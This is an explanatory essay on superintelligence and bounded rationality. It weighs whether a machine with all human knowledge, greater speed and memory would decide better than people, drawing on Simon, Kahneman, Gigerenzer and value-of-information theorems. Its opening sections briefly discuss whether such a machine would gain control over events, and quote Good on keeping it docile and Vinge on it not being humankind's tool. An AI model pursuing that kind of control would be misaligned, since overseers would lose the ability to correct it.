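# Superintelligence and bounded rationality: would a machine with all human knowledge, greater speed and greater memory judge better than people?

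## The thought experiment and its terms

A superintelligence is a hypothetical system whose cognitive performance greatly exceeds that of humans in virtually all domains. Bounded rationality is the term used by Herbert Simon, an economist and AI pioneer, for decision-making by agents with limited knowledge, memory, computation and time. All people have these limits. A well-known thought experiment combines the two ideas. A doctor choosing a treatment has read a small part of the medical literature, remembers only some of it, and has perhaps fifteen minutes to decide. Would a machine that held all human knowledge, thought much faster and had far more memory judge better than she does? If it judged better than anyone on nearly every subject, would that put it in control?

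Written out as an argument, the thought experiment has four premises:

1. Limits of knowledge, speed and memory hold human judgement back.
2. A machine could loosen all three limits.
3. Loosening them yields better decisions in nearly every domain.
4. Better decisions yield control over events.

If all four premises hold, such a machine would control events once somebody built it. The premises call for different kinds of evidence. Psychologists can measure the limits in premise 1. Premise 2 is only the modest engineering claim that such a machine is possible. Premise 3 is about how the quality of a decision depends on what goes into it, which is partly a mathematical question. Premise 4 is about conditions outside the decision-maker's mind, because capability (how well a system performs tasks when it gets the chance) differs from power, which also takes resources, access and cooperation.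 One can accept the first three premises and reject the fourth, since people can ignore good advice.

None of the four settles what goals the machine would pursue. Control over events, where an agent's goals determine what happens, whatever those goals are, is different from control over goals, where people determine which goals a system pursues. The argument does not cover the second kind. A common definition of intelligence also leaves the goals open. In *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2019) counts a machine as intelligent to the extent that its actions can be expected to achieve its objectives, whatever those are. A program that excelled at losing chess games on purpose would count as intelligent under this definition. Three claims therefore need to be kept separate: that the machine would decide better, that deciding better would let it control events, and that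 its goals would be ones people chose or would endorse.

### Bounded rationality and the ideal maximiser

Human decision-makers look limited by comparison with a character from economic theory. "Economic man", as Simon described him in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* in 1955, has very full knowledge of his surroundings, a stable and well-organised set of preferences, and enough skill at calculation to find the course of action that takes him highest on his own scale. For every action a he knows the possible outcomes s, the probability P(s | a) that each outcome follows if he takes the action, and the value V(s) that he places on it. He then picks the action with the largest expected value:

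EV(a) = Σ P(s | a) × V(s), summed over all the outcomes s.

This is the ideal maximiser, who has to list every possible outcome in advance, so that nothing unanticipated can happen to him. He also has to be able to rank any two outcomes and put a definite probability on each. Simon saw a "complete lack of evidence" that people facing choices of any complexity carry out such computations. He proposed instead a rationality that makes do with the information organisms can get and the computing they can do. This is now called bounded rationality, but in the article Simon used the words "limited" and "approximate".

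Simon's own example is the sale of a house. Offers arrive one after another, and the seller has to take or refuse each before seeing the next. Simon showed that a maximiser's lowest acceptable price on any day equals the price he can expect, on average, if he does not sell that day and sets his later prices optimally.

To illustrate the rule with invented figures, suppose the seller gets one offer a day for three days, each equally likely to fall anywhere between $10,000 and $20,000, and must sell by the third. The calculation starts from the last day, when he must take whatever he is offered, which averages $15,000. On day two, then, he should accept anything above $15,000. Half the time he gets such an offer, averaging $17,500, and half the time he waits and averages $15,000, so he can expect $16,250 if he waits until day two. On day one he should therefore accept only an offer above $16,250.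 A seller who follows this plan averages about $16,953. A seller with a simpler plan, who takes the first offer above $15,000 and otherwise accepts the last day's offer, averages $16,875.

The maximiser can do this calculation only because the example specifies the odds of every future offer, which a real seller does not know. On Simon's account, a real seller starts with a high price, watches the offers, and moves his price up or down until he accepts one. He is looking for an outcome that is good enough. Simon called this threshold an aspiration level, and suggested that it rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are not.

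Looking for a good move instead of the best one can greatly reduce the effort of choosing. Simon estimated that eight moves by each player in the middle of a chess game allow about 10²⁴ legal continuations. When he looked only for a good move, he had to examine fewer than 100 lines in each of two test positions.

Simon studied how an agent should act, given its limits. He distinguished this from the question of how to increase the agent's capabilities so that it could act more rationally as "judged from the mountain-top of a more complete model". The thought experiment starts from the second question. Its machine has looser limits than a person, but it still has limits, so it is not the ideal maximiser. It is further still from the all-knowing intelligence that Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined in the early nineteenth century.

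### What "better judgement" can mean

In the maximiser's formula, P(s | a) is a prediction and V(s) is a valuation. Judgement, in the sense of choosing an action under uncertainty, requires both. Suppose the forecast gives a 30% chance of rain. A couple planning a wedding party rate a dry garden at 10, a wet garden at 0, and a hired hall at 6 whatever the weather. The garden's expected value is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, so they choose the garden. A second couple, who have frail grandparents coming, rate a wet garden at −10 but otherwise agree with the first. Their garden's expected value is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4, so they should hire the hall. The couples choose differently from the same forecast, and neither makes a mistake. Better forecasting could improve on the 30%, but the ratings depend on what each couple values.

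The formula also assumes that the list of options is given. Simon distinguished all the actions open to an agent from the smaller set that the agent considers. He gave friends and students a problem in which one option would bring either a very large profit or ruin, with odds that nobody could compute. They were extremely reluctant to choose only from the options provided, and tried to invent others that depended less on luck. A machine might therefore judge better than a person by predicting more accurately, by thinking of an option that the person missed, or by valuing outcomes better, if some valuations are better than others.

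"Better" can also mean dominance, a strict notion from decision theory. The economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) define it in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*. Let w(d, x) be the welfare that results from action d when the world is in state x. Action d weakly dominates action c if w(d, x) ≥ w(c, x) in every possible state and w(d, x) > w(c, x) in at least one. For example, a refundable train ticket weakly dominates a non-refundable one for the same train at the same price, because it is just as good if you travel and better if you fall ill.

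In most comparisons, neither option is better every time. Suppose the motorway to work takes 30 minutes on nine days out of ten and 70 minutes on the tenth because of an accident, while the back road always takes 40. The motorway averages 34 minutes, so it is the better choice for someone who has to pick in advance and wants to save time overall. On the tenth day, though, the back road is 30 minutes faster.

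Decision-makers can be compared in the same two ways, by how they do on average or by whether one does at least as well in every case. The maximising house-seller does better on average than the lazy one, but he does not dominate, because he will sometimes refuse $16,000 on the first day and end up with $11,000 on the third. Dominitz and Manski quote a 1967 textbook by the statistician Thomas Ferguson, who called situations with a single best decision rule "rare and uninteresting", because the best action usually changes with the state of the world. Premise 3 is most naturally read as a claim about averages, so it does not imply that the machine is right each time it disagrees with a person.

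### From the ultraintelligent machine to the machine that reads everything

The idea of a machine that out-thinks everyone is older than the current use of the word "superintelligence". In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) imagined a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design a better one, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first such machine in the twentieth century. He wrote that it would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

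Good's definition doesn't specify how the machine would be superior. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) distinguished two possibilities. "Weak superhumanity" is a mind like ours that runs faster. At a million times human speed, a year's worth of thinking would take about half a minute. "Strong superhumanity" involves more than speed, though Vinge admitted that it is hard to say precisely what. He illustrated the difference by imagining a dog's mind running at very high speed and asking, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" He added that the result might be different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind before speeding it up.

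The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* is the source of the usual definition, distinguished three forms. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's guide to the relevant chapter, summarises them:

- A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only faster.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and is strongest on tasks that divide into parts.
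- A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that is beyond humans in practice, without necessarily being faster at the things humans already do.

The neuroscientist Christof Koch illustrated the three forms of superintelligence with Einstein in *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*, his 2015 review of Bostrom's book in Scientific American. A fast version of Einstein would arrive at general relativity within an hour of first thinking about spacetime, instead of a decade. A collective version would be a team of Einsteins. Koch illustrated quality with the gap between Einstein and a person with an intellectual disability. Bostrom held that the forms differ in what they can do directly, but that any of them could eventually produce the others, so all three could achieve the same things in the long run.

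The thought experiment mostly describes the speed form, with a larger memory and all human knowledge added. Like a collective, the machine brings together knowledge now scattered across millions of people and books, but storing what many people know is not the same as having many minds at work. Nothing in the description gives the machine quality in Bostrom's sense. Enough knowledge, speed and memory might amount to it, or the machine might be like Vinge's sped-up dog, with more knowledge and memory but no better ability to think.

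Good and Bostrom define their machines by performance, whereas the thought experiment specifies what its machine has and leaves open how well it would perform. Calling the machine a superintelligence from the outset would therefore assume premise 3. Bostrom's definition also requires breadth, but Simon in 1955 expected computers to have uneven abilities. He guessed that on a comprehensive intelligence test, man and machine would each look like a genius in areas where the other looked hopeless.

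The machine in the thought experiment most closely resembles the ones Russell described in *3 principles for creating safer AI* (2017), a talk to a general audience. He looked ahead to machines that will have read everything the human race has ever written. He argued that the real world is a decision problem like Go, though a much harder one. Machines that look further ahead than people can, and have more information, would make better decisions in it than people do, which is premise 3 almost word for word. In his book two years later, Russell wrote that general-purpose AI would have access to "all the knowledge and skills of the ...", which is more than its libraries contain. But the book's preface is more guarded than the talk, treating machines that far exceed human decision-making as a possibility to plan for.

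These writers agree fairly well about what the machine could do, but much less about how it would relate to people. One passage of *Human Compatible* describes it as a service that could put the equivalent of an entire organisation at everyone's disposal, politics and economics permitting. Good believed that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Vinge answered that a machine of the sort Good described would not be humankind's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees.

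## What limits human judgement

Psychologists have measured all three of the limits in premise 1. They have also traced much bad judgement to other causes, some of them outside the person's mind. This matters to the thought experiment because loosening a limit improves judgement only where that limit caused the error.

### Memory, options and speed

Working memory is the small store of things people keep in mind while using them. Miller (1956), in *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*, reviewed experiments in which people heard a list once and tried to repeat it. They could repeat about nine binary digits, seven decimal digits or five one-syllable words. Five words drawn at random from a list of a thousand carry about 50 bits of information, while nine binary digits carry nine bits. The limit therefore applies to the number of items, which Miller called chunks, however much information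 each one holds.

People can get round the limit by making bigger chunks. The psychologist Sidney Smith taught himself to rename short runs of binary digits as single numbers, such as 101 as 5, and could then repeat about 40 binary digits.

Miller suspected that there was nothing special about seven. Cowan (2001), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, argued that the true limit is lower because grouping and rehearsal help people in ordinary memory tests. For example, someone who knows the American acronyms can remember the letters FBICBSIBMIRS as four chunks instead of twelve. When experimenters prevent grouping and rehearsal, for example by making people repeat a word while the list appears, adults hold about four chunks on average. Psychologists still argue about what the limit consists of. Oberauer (2019), in *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, found that when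 people made mistakes on longer lists, they mostly gave another word from the same list and seldom one from outside it, so they had kept the words but lost track of which belonged where.

Even comparing three flats by rent, size and journey to work involves nine facts, more than the four chunks that working memory can hold. Writing the facts down solves this, so a small working memory probably limits judgement most when there is no time to write, or when the difficulty is in seeing how a large number of facts relate to one another.

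People also consider few options at a time. In the 1980s the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues studied how commanders of firefighting crews make decisions. The commanders usually thought of just one course of action, as Kahneman and Klein recall in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). The researchers had guessed that time pressure would limit them to comparing two.

Deliberate reasoning is slow, and people do it more or less one step at a time. Few drivers could work out 17 × 24 while turning across heavy traffic. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister calculated that a very good typist produces about ten bits of information a second, since 120 words a minute is about ten characters a second and English text carries roughly one bit per character. They found rates of the same order in many other activities, but estimated that the senses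 take in about a billion bits a second.

### Bias and noise

These limits matter only if they lead to worse judgements. Judgements can be bad in two ways, which Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein call bias and noise in *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, an extract from their 2021 book *Noise*. An estate agency is biased if it values houses too high on average, and noisy if its agents give widely different values for the same house.

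A simple identity connects them:

mean squared error = bias² + noise².

Bias here is the average error, and noise is the standard deviation of the errors. Suppose four agents value a house that later sells for $300,000. They say $280,000, $300,000, $320,000 and $340,000, so their errors, in thousands of dollars, are −20, 0, 20 and 40. The average error is 10, so bias² is 100. The errors lie 30, 10, 10 and 30 away from that average, so noise² is (900 + 100 + 100 + 900) / 4 = 500. The mean squared error is (400 + 0 + 400 + 1,600) / 4 = 600, which is the sum of bias² and noise². Taking $10,000 off every valuation would remove the bias but reduce the mean squared error only to 500, whereas having all four agents agree on $310,000 would remove the noise and reduce it to 100.

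Kahneman told Nesterak in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About 'Noise'* that he suspected many real organisations resemble this one, with more noise than bias. Noise is easy to overlook because it never shows in a single decision. A company can easily measure it by asking several employees about the same case and seeing how much their answers differ, even if nobody knows the right answer. Kahneman and his co-authors call this a noise audit.

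The best-known audit took place in 2015 with 48 underwriters at a large insurance company, according to Insurance Thought Leadership's *Our Big Problem Noise*. The underwriters, who specialised in this kind of work, each priced realistic cases, such as insuring a financial firm against fraud. Conversable Economist's *Bias Has Been Overestimated at the Expense of Noise* (2019) quotes Kahneman's account of the scoring, which divides the difference between two randomly chosen underwriters' premiums by the average of those premiums. Premiums of $14,500 and $25,500, for example, differ by 55%. The company's executives expected about 10%. The median was 55% for the underwriters and 43% for the claims adjusters, who decide how much to pay out, as strategy+business reports in *How noisy is your company*. In one study of criminal sentencing, two randomly chosen judges also differed, by 3.5 years on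 average in cases where the mean sentence was seven years, according to Next Big Idea Club's summary of *Noise*.

An audit of this kind can show that most of the premiums must be wrong, since they disagree, but it can't detect a bias that all the underwriters shared. The disagreement is awkward for premise 1 because the underwriters were specialists reading identical files, so none of them lacked facts about the case that a colleague had.

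### Experts against formulas

Noise also helps to explain why simple statistical formulas tend to predict more accurately than people, one of the most repeated findings in psychology. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared such formulas with people, mostly clinical psychologists, in predicting outcomes such as academic success and whether offenders would turn violent. The formulas were based on only part of the information the clinicians had, yet they were more accurate in almost every study.

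A 2000 meta-analysis by William Grove and his colleagues covered 136 such comparisons, mostly from psychology and medicine. The formula did better in 63 studies, the two were about equal in 65, and the human judges did better in eight. On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006), covering 67 studies of predictions by mental health practitioners, also found a modest advantage for statistics. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl attributed the eight exceptions partly to chance and partly to the clinicians having more data than the formulas.

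The formulas were seldom less accurate than the people, but their advantage was small, and in just over half the studies they had none. They were still often wrong. Their advantage comes from consistency rather than superior knowledge. In 1970 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to judge from personality-test profiles whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician, he worked out a formula that predicted the clinician's judgements from the test's 11 scales. On new cases, the formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician it imitated. It used no information about the patients that the clinician lacked, but it always gave the same answer for the same profile, whereas people who see the same case twice often reach different conclusions.

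Kahneman and Klein think formulas have a clear advantage over people in two settings. In the first, the available clues are so weak that people have trouble finding them and using them consistently. In the second, the task is almost perfectly predictable and people fail only because their attention lapses, as with driving an airport shuttle train. A formula may add little in the wide range of work between these extremes. Building one also requires a suitable list of variables, a measurable outcome, many similar past cases, and conditions that stay the same, and somebody may still have to override it in an unusual case.

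### When expertise is real

Chess masters and Meehl's clinicians were all experienced professionals. In *Competence in experts* (1992), Shanteau noticed that researchers who were pessimistic about experts had mostly studied people who judge human behaviour, while the optimists had studied fields such as physics. He sorted professions by how well their members perform. Astronomers, test pilots, livestock judges, accountants and chess masters were among those who did well, while clinical psychologists, court judges, stockbrokers, college admissions officers and intelligence analysts did badly. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists, because they were good at some parts of their work and poor at others.

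The difference comes mostly from the task, and has little to do with intelligence or education. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016), which draws on Shanteau's work, contrasts weather forecasters with intelligence analysts. The forecaster faces the same task every day, uses the same criteria, and soon finds out whether it rained. The analyst may get a different kind of problem each time, and may never learn whether the answer was right.

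Klein's fire commanders show how good human judgement can be in the right conditions. In his recognition-primed decision model, the commander recognises a fire as a familiar type, which brings a plausible course of action to mind. The commander then imagines carrying it out in this particular building. If it seems to work, the crew does it. If there is a problem, the commander adjusts the plan, and turns to the next most plausible idea only if no easy adjustment will do. This is close to Simon's search for an option that is good enough. It succeeds because the first idea is usually a good one, which depends on more than a decade of experience with real and imagined fires. Chess masters work in a similar way, recognising an estimated 50,000 to 100,000 patterns at sight.

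The same process explains intuitions that look almost magical. Some nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive, but at first they couldn't say how. When researchers took them through particular cases in detail, the nurses identified a range of signs. Some were not yet in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults.

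Kahneman was known for documenting the errors of intuition and Klein for documenting its successes, but when they tried to settle their differences, they found that they mostly agreed. In their view, skilled intuition needs a regular environment, where the clues a person can observe have a stable relationship to what happens next, and a chance to learn that relationship through long practice with quick, clear feedback. A nurse on a busy ward has both, while someone picking individual shares has little or nothing of either, because the market price already reflects any useful public information.

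Misleading feedback can make judgement worse, even when it is regular. One physician in the early twentieth century had a reputation for sensing which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so he spread the disease and made his predictions come true.

Many people whose intuitions are worthless feel very sure of them. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt strongly that he knew how each would turn out. Reports from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, yet he remained just as confident in the next one. Kahneman and Klein conclude that we should decide whether to trust an expert by looking at the environment and the expert's chances to learn from it, and give little weight to how certain the expert feels.

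### Why using less information can work better

People ignore most of the information available to them. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues argue that ignoring information is often the better policy, even for someone with unlimited time. They therefore reject the assumption, made in the discussion so far, that people would judge better if they used more of it.

Gigerenzer's standard example is a rule called take-the-best. To guess which of two cities is larger, a person using the rule starts with the most reliable clue, say whether a city is a national capital. If only one of them is, the person chooses it and stops. Otherwise, they move on to the next most reliable clue. In 1999 Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein compared the rule with multiple regression, a standard statistical method that weighs all the clues together. They used 20 sets of real data, on subjects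 ranging from house prices to school drop-out rates. On the data used to set up the two methods, regression was right 77% of the time and take-the-best 75%. On new data, take-the-best was right 71% of the time and regression 68%. Take-the-best used 2.4 clues on average, and regression used 7.7.

The explanation is a trade-off between bias and variance. Variance measures how much a method's answer would change with a different sample of data, and corresponds to noise² in the estate agents example. For example, a baker with two shops wants to know how many loaves each sells on an average day. The true averages are 102 and 98, and daily sales at each shop have a standard deviation of 10. He could work out a separate average for each shop, or pool all the records and use one figure for both.

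With n days of records from each shop, the separate averages have no bias and a variance of 10² / n = 100/n. The pooled figure has a bias of 2 loaves for each shop, because it aims at 100, but it rests on twice as many days, so its variance is only 50/n. The expected squared errors are therefore:

- separate averages: 100/n
- pooled average: 4 + 50/n

After five days, the separate averages have an expected squared error of 20 and the pooled average has 14, so the baker does better to ignore a real difference between his shops. After 50 days the errors are 2 and 5, and he should use separate averages. The two methods have equal error at 12.5 days. A method that estimates more quantities from the same records fits more of their random variation. The error this causes shrinks as the records grow, while the bias of the simpler method stays the same.

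In some fields, a complex model needs a great deal of data before it beats a simple rule. In *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (2009), Victor DeMiguel, Lorenzo Garlappi and Raman Uppal compared dividing money equally among the available assets with 14 models that use past returns to choose the proportions. None of the models consistently beat the equal split. The three researchers calculated that, with 25 assets, the standard optimising model would need about 3,000 months of data, or 250 years, before it could be expected to do so, and the economy would change in that time.

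Ignorance can help in another way. Goldstein and Gigerenzer asked American and German students whether San Diego or San Antonio had more inhabitants. About 62% of the Americans and all of the Germans correctly chose San Diego. Many of the Germans chose it because they had never heard of San Antonio. People hear more about large cities, so not having heard of a city suggests that it is smaller. The Americans couldn't use this clue because they had heard of both. The advantage disappears if better-known cities aren't generally larger, or if a person knows enough about the cities to judge better without the clue. A machine with all human knowledge couldn't use the clue either, but it would know the populations from the census.

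These results are good evidence that people who use few clues may be judging well, but much weaker evidence against the machine. The baker has too few records, and a perfect memory would not change that. But a machine with plenty of computing power can try both methods on past data and keep whichever predicts better. It can also give a clue partial weight. Paula Parpart, Matt Jones and Bradley Love (2018), in *Heuristics as Bayesian Inference Under Extreme Priors*, showed that rules such as take-the-best are extreme cases of statistical methods that use all the clues but limit the weight given to the data. Intermediate versions usually predicted best.

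### Which shortfalls a machine would escape

Some human shortfalls come directly from the limits in premise 1. A fire commander who meets a skyscraper fire with unexpected damage to the heat shielding may not know how to respond because he has never seen one. Other crews or engineers may have studied such a case, but he hasn't read their reports and has no time to read them now. The doctor with fifteen minutes per patient is in the same position. A machine with more knowledge, speed and memory would have an advantage in these cases.

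It is harder to say whether more knowledge, speed and memory would cure inconsistency and carelessness. Kahneman and Klein describe a puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Asked for the price of the ball, about half the students at universities such as Princeton and MIT, and up to 90% at less selective ones, say 10 cents. The correct answer is 5 cents. These students know the arithmetic and have time to check their answer, but they don't check it. A machine might well avoid such lapses, but it would do so by checking its work and treating like cases alike. More memory and speed would make that easier but wouldn't guarantee it. People can already get part of this gain by using formulas. Goldberg's formulas needed 11 numbers and some multiplication, so a fair test would compare the machine with an expert who uses a formula, as well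 as with an expert working alone.

Other limits come from the environment, and the machine would share them. A college admissions officer never finds out how the rejected applicants would have done. Nobody else does either, so a machine with all human knowledge would still lack the answer. Political events may not be regular enough to forecast far ahead. In the psychologist Philip Tetlock's long study, experts making long-range political forecasts did no better than ordinary newspaper readers.

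It is difficult to say how far human judgement in fields like these falls short of the best possible. The 65 ties between experts and formulas might mean that both had extracted nearly everything useful from the information, or that both were missing the same things. For strong clues, Kahneman and Klein lean towards the first explanation. People with enough practice and accurate feedback generally find strong clues, and the studies in Meehl's tradition found no case of a formula using a highly reliable sign that clinicians had missed. Formulas are better than people at finding weak clues, but the formulas in these studies were simple and used few variables, so their results don't show how many weak clues a far more capable system would find, or how much those clues would together improve its judgement.

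## When more information and computation guarantee better decisions

Statisticians and philosophers have proved that, under certain conditions, free information never makes decisions worse on average, and a similar argument covers extra computing power. These results are the precise argument for premise 3, that loosening the limits on knowledge, speed and memory yields better decisions. But it is hard to estimate how much a very capable system would gain from many weak clues, and the conditions fail in some quite ordinary situations that a machine would also face.

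### The value of free information

Suppose that 30% of patients with certain symptoms have a disease. On some scale of health, treating an ill patient is worth 10, treating a healthy one is worth −4 because of side effects, and leaving anyone untreated is worth 0. With no test, a doctor has to treat all of these patients or none. Treating them all is worth 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 4 = 0.2 per patient, which is slightly better than 0, so she treats them all.

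Now she gets a free test that gives the right answer for 80% of ill patients and 80% of healthy ones. Out of every 100 patients, she can expect:

| Test result | Ill | Healthy | Value of treating the whole row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 24 | 14 | 24 × 10 − 14 × 4 = 184 |
| Negative | 6 | 56 | 6 × 10 − 56 × 4 = −164 |

She should treat only the patients who test positive. That is worth 184 per hundred patients, or an average of 1.84 per patient. With a perfect test, she would treat only the 30 ill patients, which would be worth an average of 3.0 across all hundred.

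In 1967 I. J. Good, who had described the ultraintelligent machine two years earlier, proved that an agent who maximises expected value does at least as well, on average, by looking at free evidence before choosing as by choosing without it. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) sets out the proof, and the table illustrates its main idea. Without the test, the doctor has to pick one action for both rows, and treating everyone gives 184 − 164 = 20. With the test, she can pick the better action in each row, so she keeps the 184 and replaces the −164 with 0. Picking row by row can't give a smaller total, because she can still pick the same action in every row.

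In symbols, let P(s, e) be the probability that the state is s and the evidence turns out to be e, and let V(a, s) be the value of action a in state s. Then:

Σₑ maxₐ Σₛ P(s, e) × V(a, s) ≥ maxₐ Σₑ Σₛ P(s, e) × V(a, s)

The left side is the expected value of looking at the evidence before choosing, and the right side is the expected value of choosing without looking. They are equal when the same action is best whatever the evidence is. A test that was right only 51% of the time would be worth nothing to this doctor, because treating the patients who tested negative would still be her best choice.

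Good was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why a gambler should prefer a probability based on everything he knows about a horse to one based on a single fact about its jockey, if both are correct given their evidence. Others had found the answer before Good. Torsell traces the idea to a 1931 article by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson. The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey, who died in 1930, left a similar proof in a note published in 1990 as *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*.

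The test leaves six in every hundred patients worse off, those who are ill but test negative. Each would have gained 10 if the doctor had treated everyone, but gets 0 because she trusts the test. The informed doctor still does better on average, since she spares 56 healthy patients a harm of 4 each, a total of 224, while the six lose 60. Because of those six, she doesn't dominate the uninformed doctor. With a perfect test, she would dominate the policy of treating everyone, since she would do just as well with each ill patient and better with each healthy one.

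Ahmed and Salow make the same point in *Don't Look Now* about a racing tip, which may mislead the gambler even if listening to it was the better policy. Better but imperfect information could mislead a machine in the same way.

### Comparing two sources of information

Good compared having a source of information with not having it. A doctor and a machine would each have their own sources, so the thought experiment also needs a way to compare sources. The statistician David Blackwell provided one in *Comparison of Experiments* (1951). He counted source X as more informative than source Y if a person using X could achieve anything that a person using Y could, whatever was at stake. His *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953) extended the theory to sources with any number of possible results.

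Under Blackwell's theorem, as QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* explains, every decision-maker who maximises expected value does at least as well with X as with Y exactly when adding random errors to X could produce Y. For example, if a nurse reverses one in eight results of a 90% accurate medical test at random, its accuracy falls to 80%, because 0.9 × 7/8 + 0.1 × 1/8 = 0.8. A doctor with the 90% test could reverse results the same way herself if that ever helped her, so she can't be worse off than with the 80% test, whatever share of her patients are ill and whatever the treatment is worth.

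For many pairs of sources, neither is more informative in this sense, and which one is better depends on the stakes. For example, a sensitive test might detect every ill patient but also come out positive for half the healthy ones, while a strict test is never positive for a healthy patient but misses half the ill. With the values above, the sensitive test is worth 1.6 per patient and the strict test 1.5. If the side effects cost 6 instead of 4, the sensitive test's value falls to 0.9 and the strict test's doesn't change.

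A machine that had all of a doctor's information and more would have the more informative source, since it could always ignore the extra. But the doctor may notice a patient's colour or hesitation, and if nobody passes that on, the machine lacks some of her information. Even if it had read every medical journal, she would still have better information for some decisions.

### The best program for a given machine

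Good's and Blackwell's results assume that a decision-maker can work out the best action instantly and at no cost. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), dropped that assumption. They pointed out that a chess program can be guaranteed to choose the right move and still take 10⁵⁰ times too long to choose it. They proposed judging whole programs instead of single actions, by how well each program does on the hardware available:

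l_opt = argmax V(l, M, E), over all programs l in L_M.

Here M is the machine, L_M is the set of programs it can run, and E is the set of situations it may meet, with their probabilities. V is the average value of the results when program l runs on M in those situations, including the effects of any delay. "Argmax" means the program with the largest V. A bounded-optimal agent runs that program, so no other program on that machine would do better on average.

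One of their examples has three decision procedures, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and produce decisions worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. If the deadline is six seconds away, the best program runs the five-second procedure and scores 0.5. On hardware twice as fast, the seven-second procedure finishes in 3.5 seconds, so the best program scores 0.7.

This example illustrates a general argument. Suppose new hardware can run every program that the old hardware could, no slower. It can then match the old hardware's best performance by running the same program and pausing wherever it would otherwise act too early. The best possible score on the new hardware is therefore at least as high as on the old. Mathematicians call such a relationship monotonic, because one quantity never falls as the other rises. The results on information rest on the same principle, that adding options can't lower the value of the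 best option if the old ones are still available.

The argument does not imply that anyone will find the best program. Even a computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold any one of 2 to the power of 67 million different programs. At least one of them plays the best chess possible on that computer, but Russell and Subramanian could not say which. A larger machine can run better programs, but there are vastly more programs to search through, so a fast machine with a poor program can lose to a slow one with a good program. The comparison with people also assumes that the machine could run whatever procedures a human brain uses, at least as fast as the brain does.

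### Where the guarantees fail

These results apply only when information and thinking are free. The 80% test raises the average from 0.2 to 1.84, so the doctor should use it only if its expense, delay and discomfort together amount to less than 1.64 per patient. Ahmed and Salow point out that nobody should pay every accountant in town to check one tax return. Thinking also takes time and computation, and Good proposed in 1971 that a rational agent should take this into account. Russell and Subramanian replied that working out how long to think can be harder than the original problem. A faster machine would need less time for the same thinking, though extra thinking may add less and less. It would still have to wait for the laboratory if it needed the result of a biopsy.

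True information can lead to worse decisions when the decision-maker's model is wrong. Suppose that an outbreak has raised the share of ill patients from 30% to 80%, but the doctor hasn't heard about it. Treating everyone would now be worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 4 = 7.2 per patient. Still assuming 30%, she follows her test instead. Of every 100 patients, she treats 64 of the 80 who are ill and 4 of the 20 who are healthy, for an average of 6.24. She is right about the test's accuracy, but she would do better to ignore the test and treat everyone. Good's proof uses the decision-maker's own probabilities, so it guarantees an improvement only as measured by those probabilities.

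Dominitz and Manski argue that the main role of intelligence in decision theory is to specify which states of the world are possible. An agent that leaves out a possible state may reject as dominated the only action that would work in that state. If it counts too many states as possible, it ignores things it has good reason to believe. More computing power helps an agent work through a list of possible states but doesn't guarantee that the list is realistic, and more data of the same kind may not help if the crucial data are missing.

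Ahmed and Salow describe a stranger case, in which the evidence is true but inexact. An unmarked clock has one hand, which can point in any of 60 directions, numbered from 0 to 59. A glance narrows the direction to three neighbouring numbers, with the true one in the middle. If the hand points to 53, the glance leaves 52, 53 and 54. Two of these are even, so the observer concludes that the number is probably even, when it is odd. She makes the same kind of mistake wherever the hand points. Suppose someone offers her two bets, one on odd and one on even, each costing 60 cents and paying a dollar. She would refuse both before looking, but buy the losing one afterwards.

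She can't correct for this because she doesn't know exactly which three numbers are still possible after her glance. If she did, she would know the middle one was right. Good's proof assumes that an observer learns exactly which of several non-overlapping answers is true, and philosophers disagree about whether human perception works that way. A machine that records its sensor readings as exact numbers would probably fit the assumption better than a person.

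Information can also hurt someone when other people respond to the fact that he has it. Suppose that treating the disease costs the patient $10,000. Before any test, an insurer would pay $3,000 on average and offers to cover him for $3,200, which he might accept to avoid the risk. Then he takes a free, perfect test, and the insurer learns that he has taken it but not the result. The insurer will suspect that he wants cover because he is ill, so it will ask for at least $10,000, and he can no longer insure himself against the bill.

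Bassan, Gossner and colleagues (1997), in *'I Don't Want to Know !'*, found that when people's choices affect one another, information can have almost any effect on who gains or loses. It can benefit everyone, only the person who receives it, or only the person who doesn't, or it can leave everyone worse off. The exceptions occur only in zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, and only under certain conditions.

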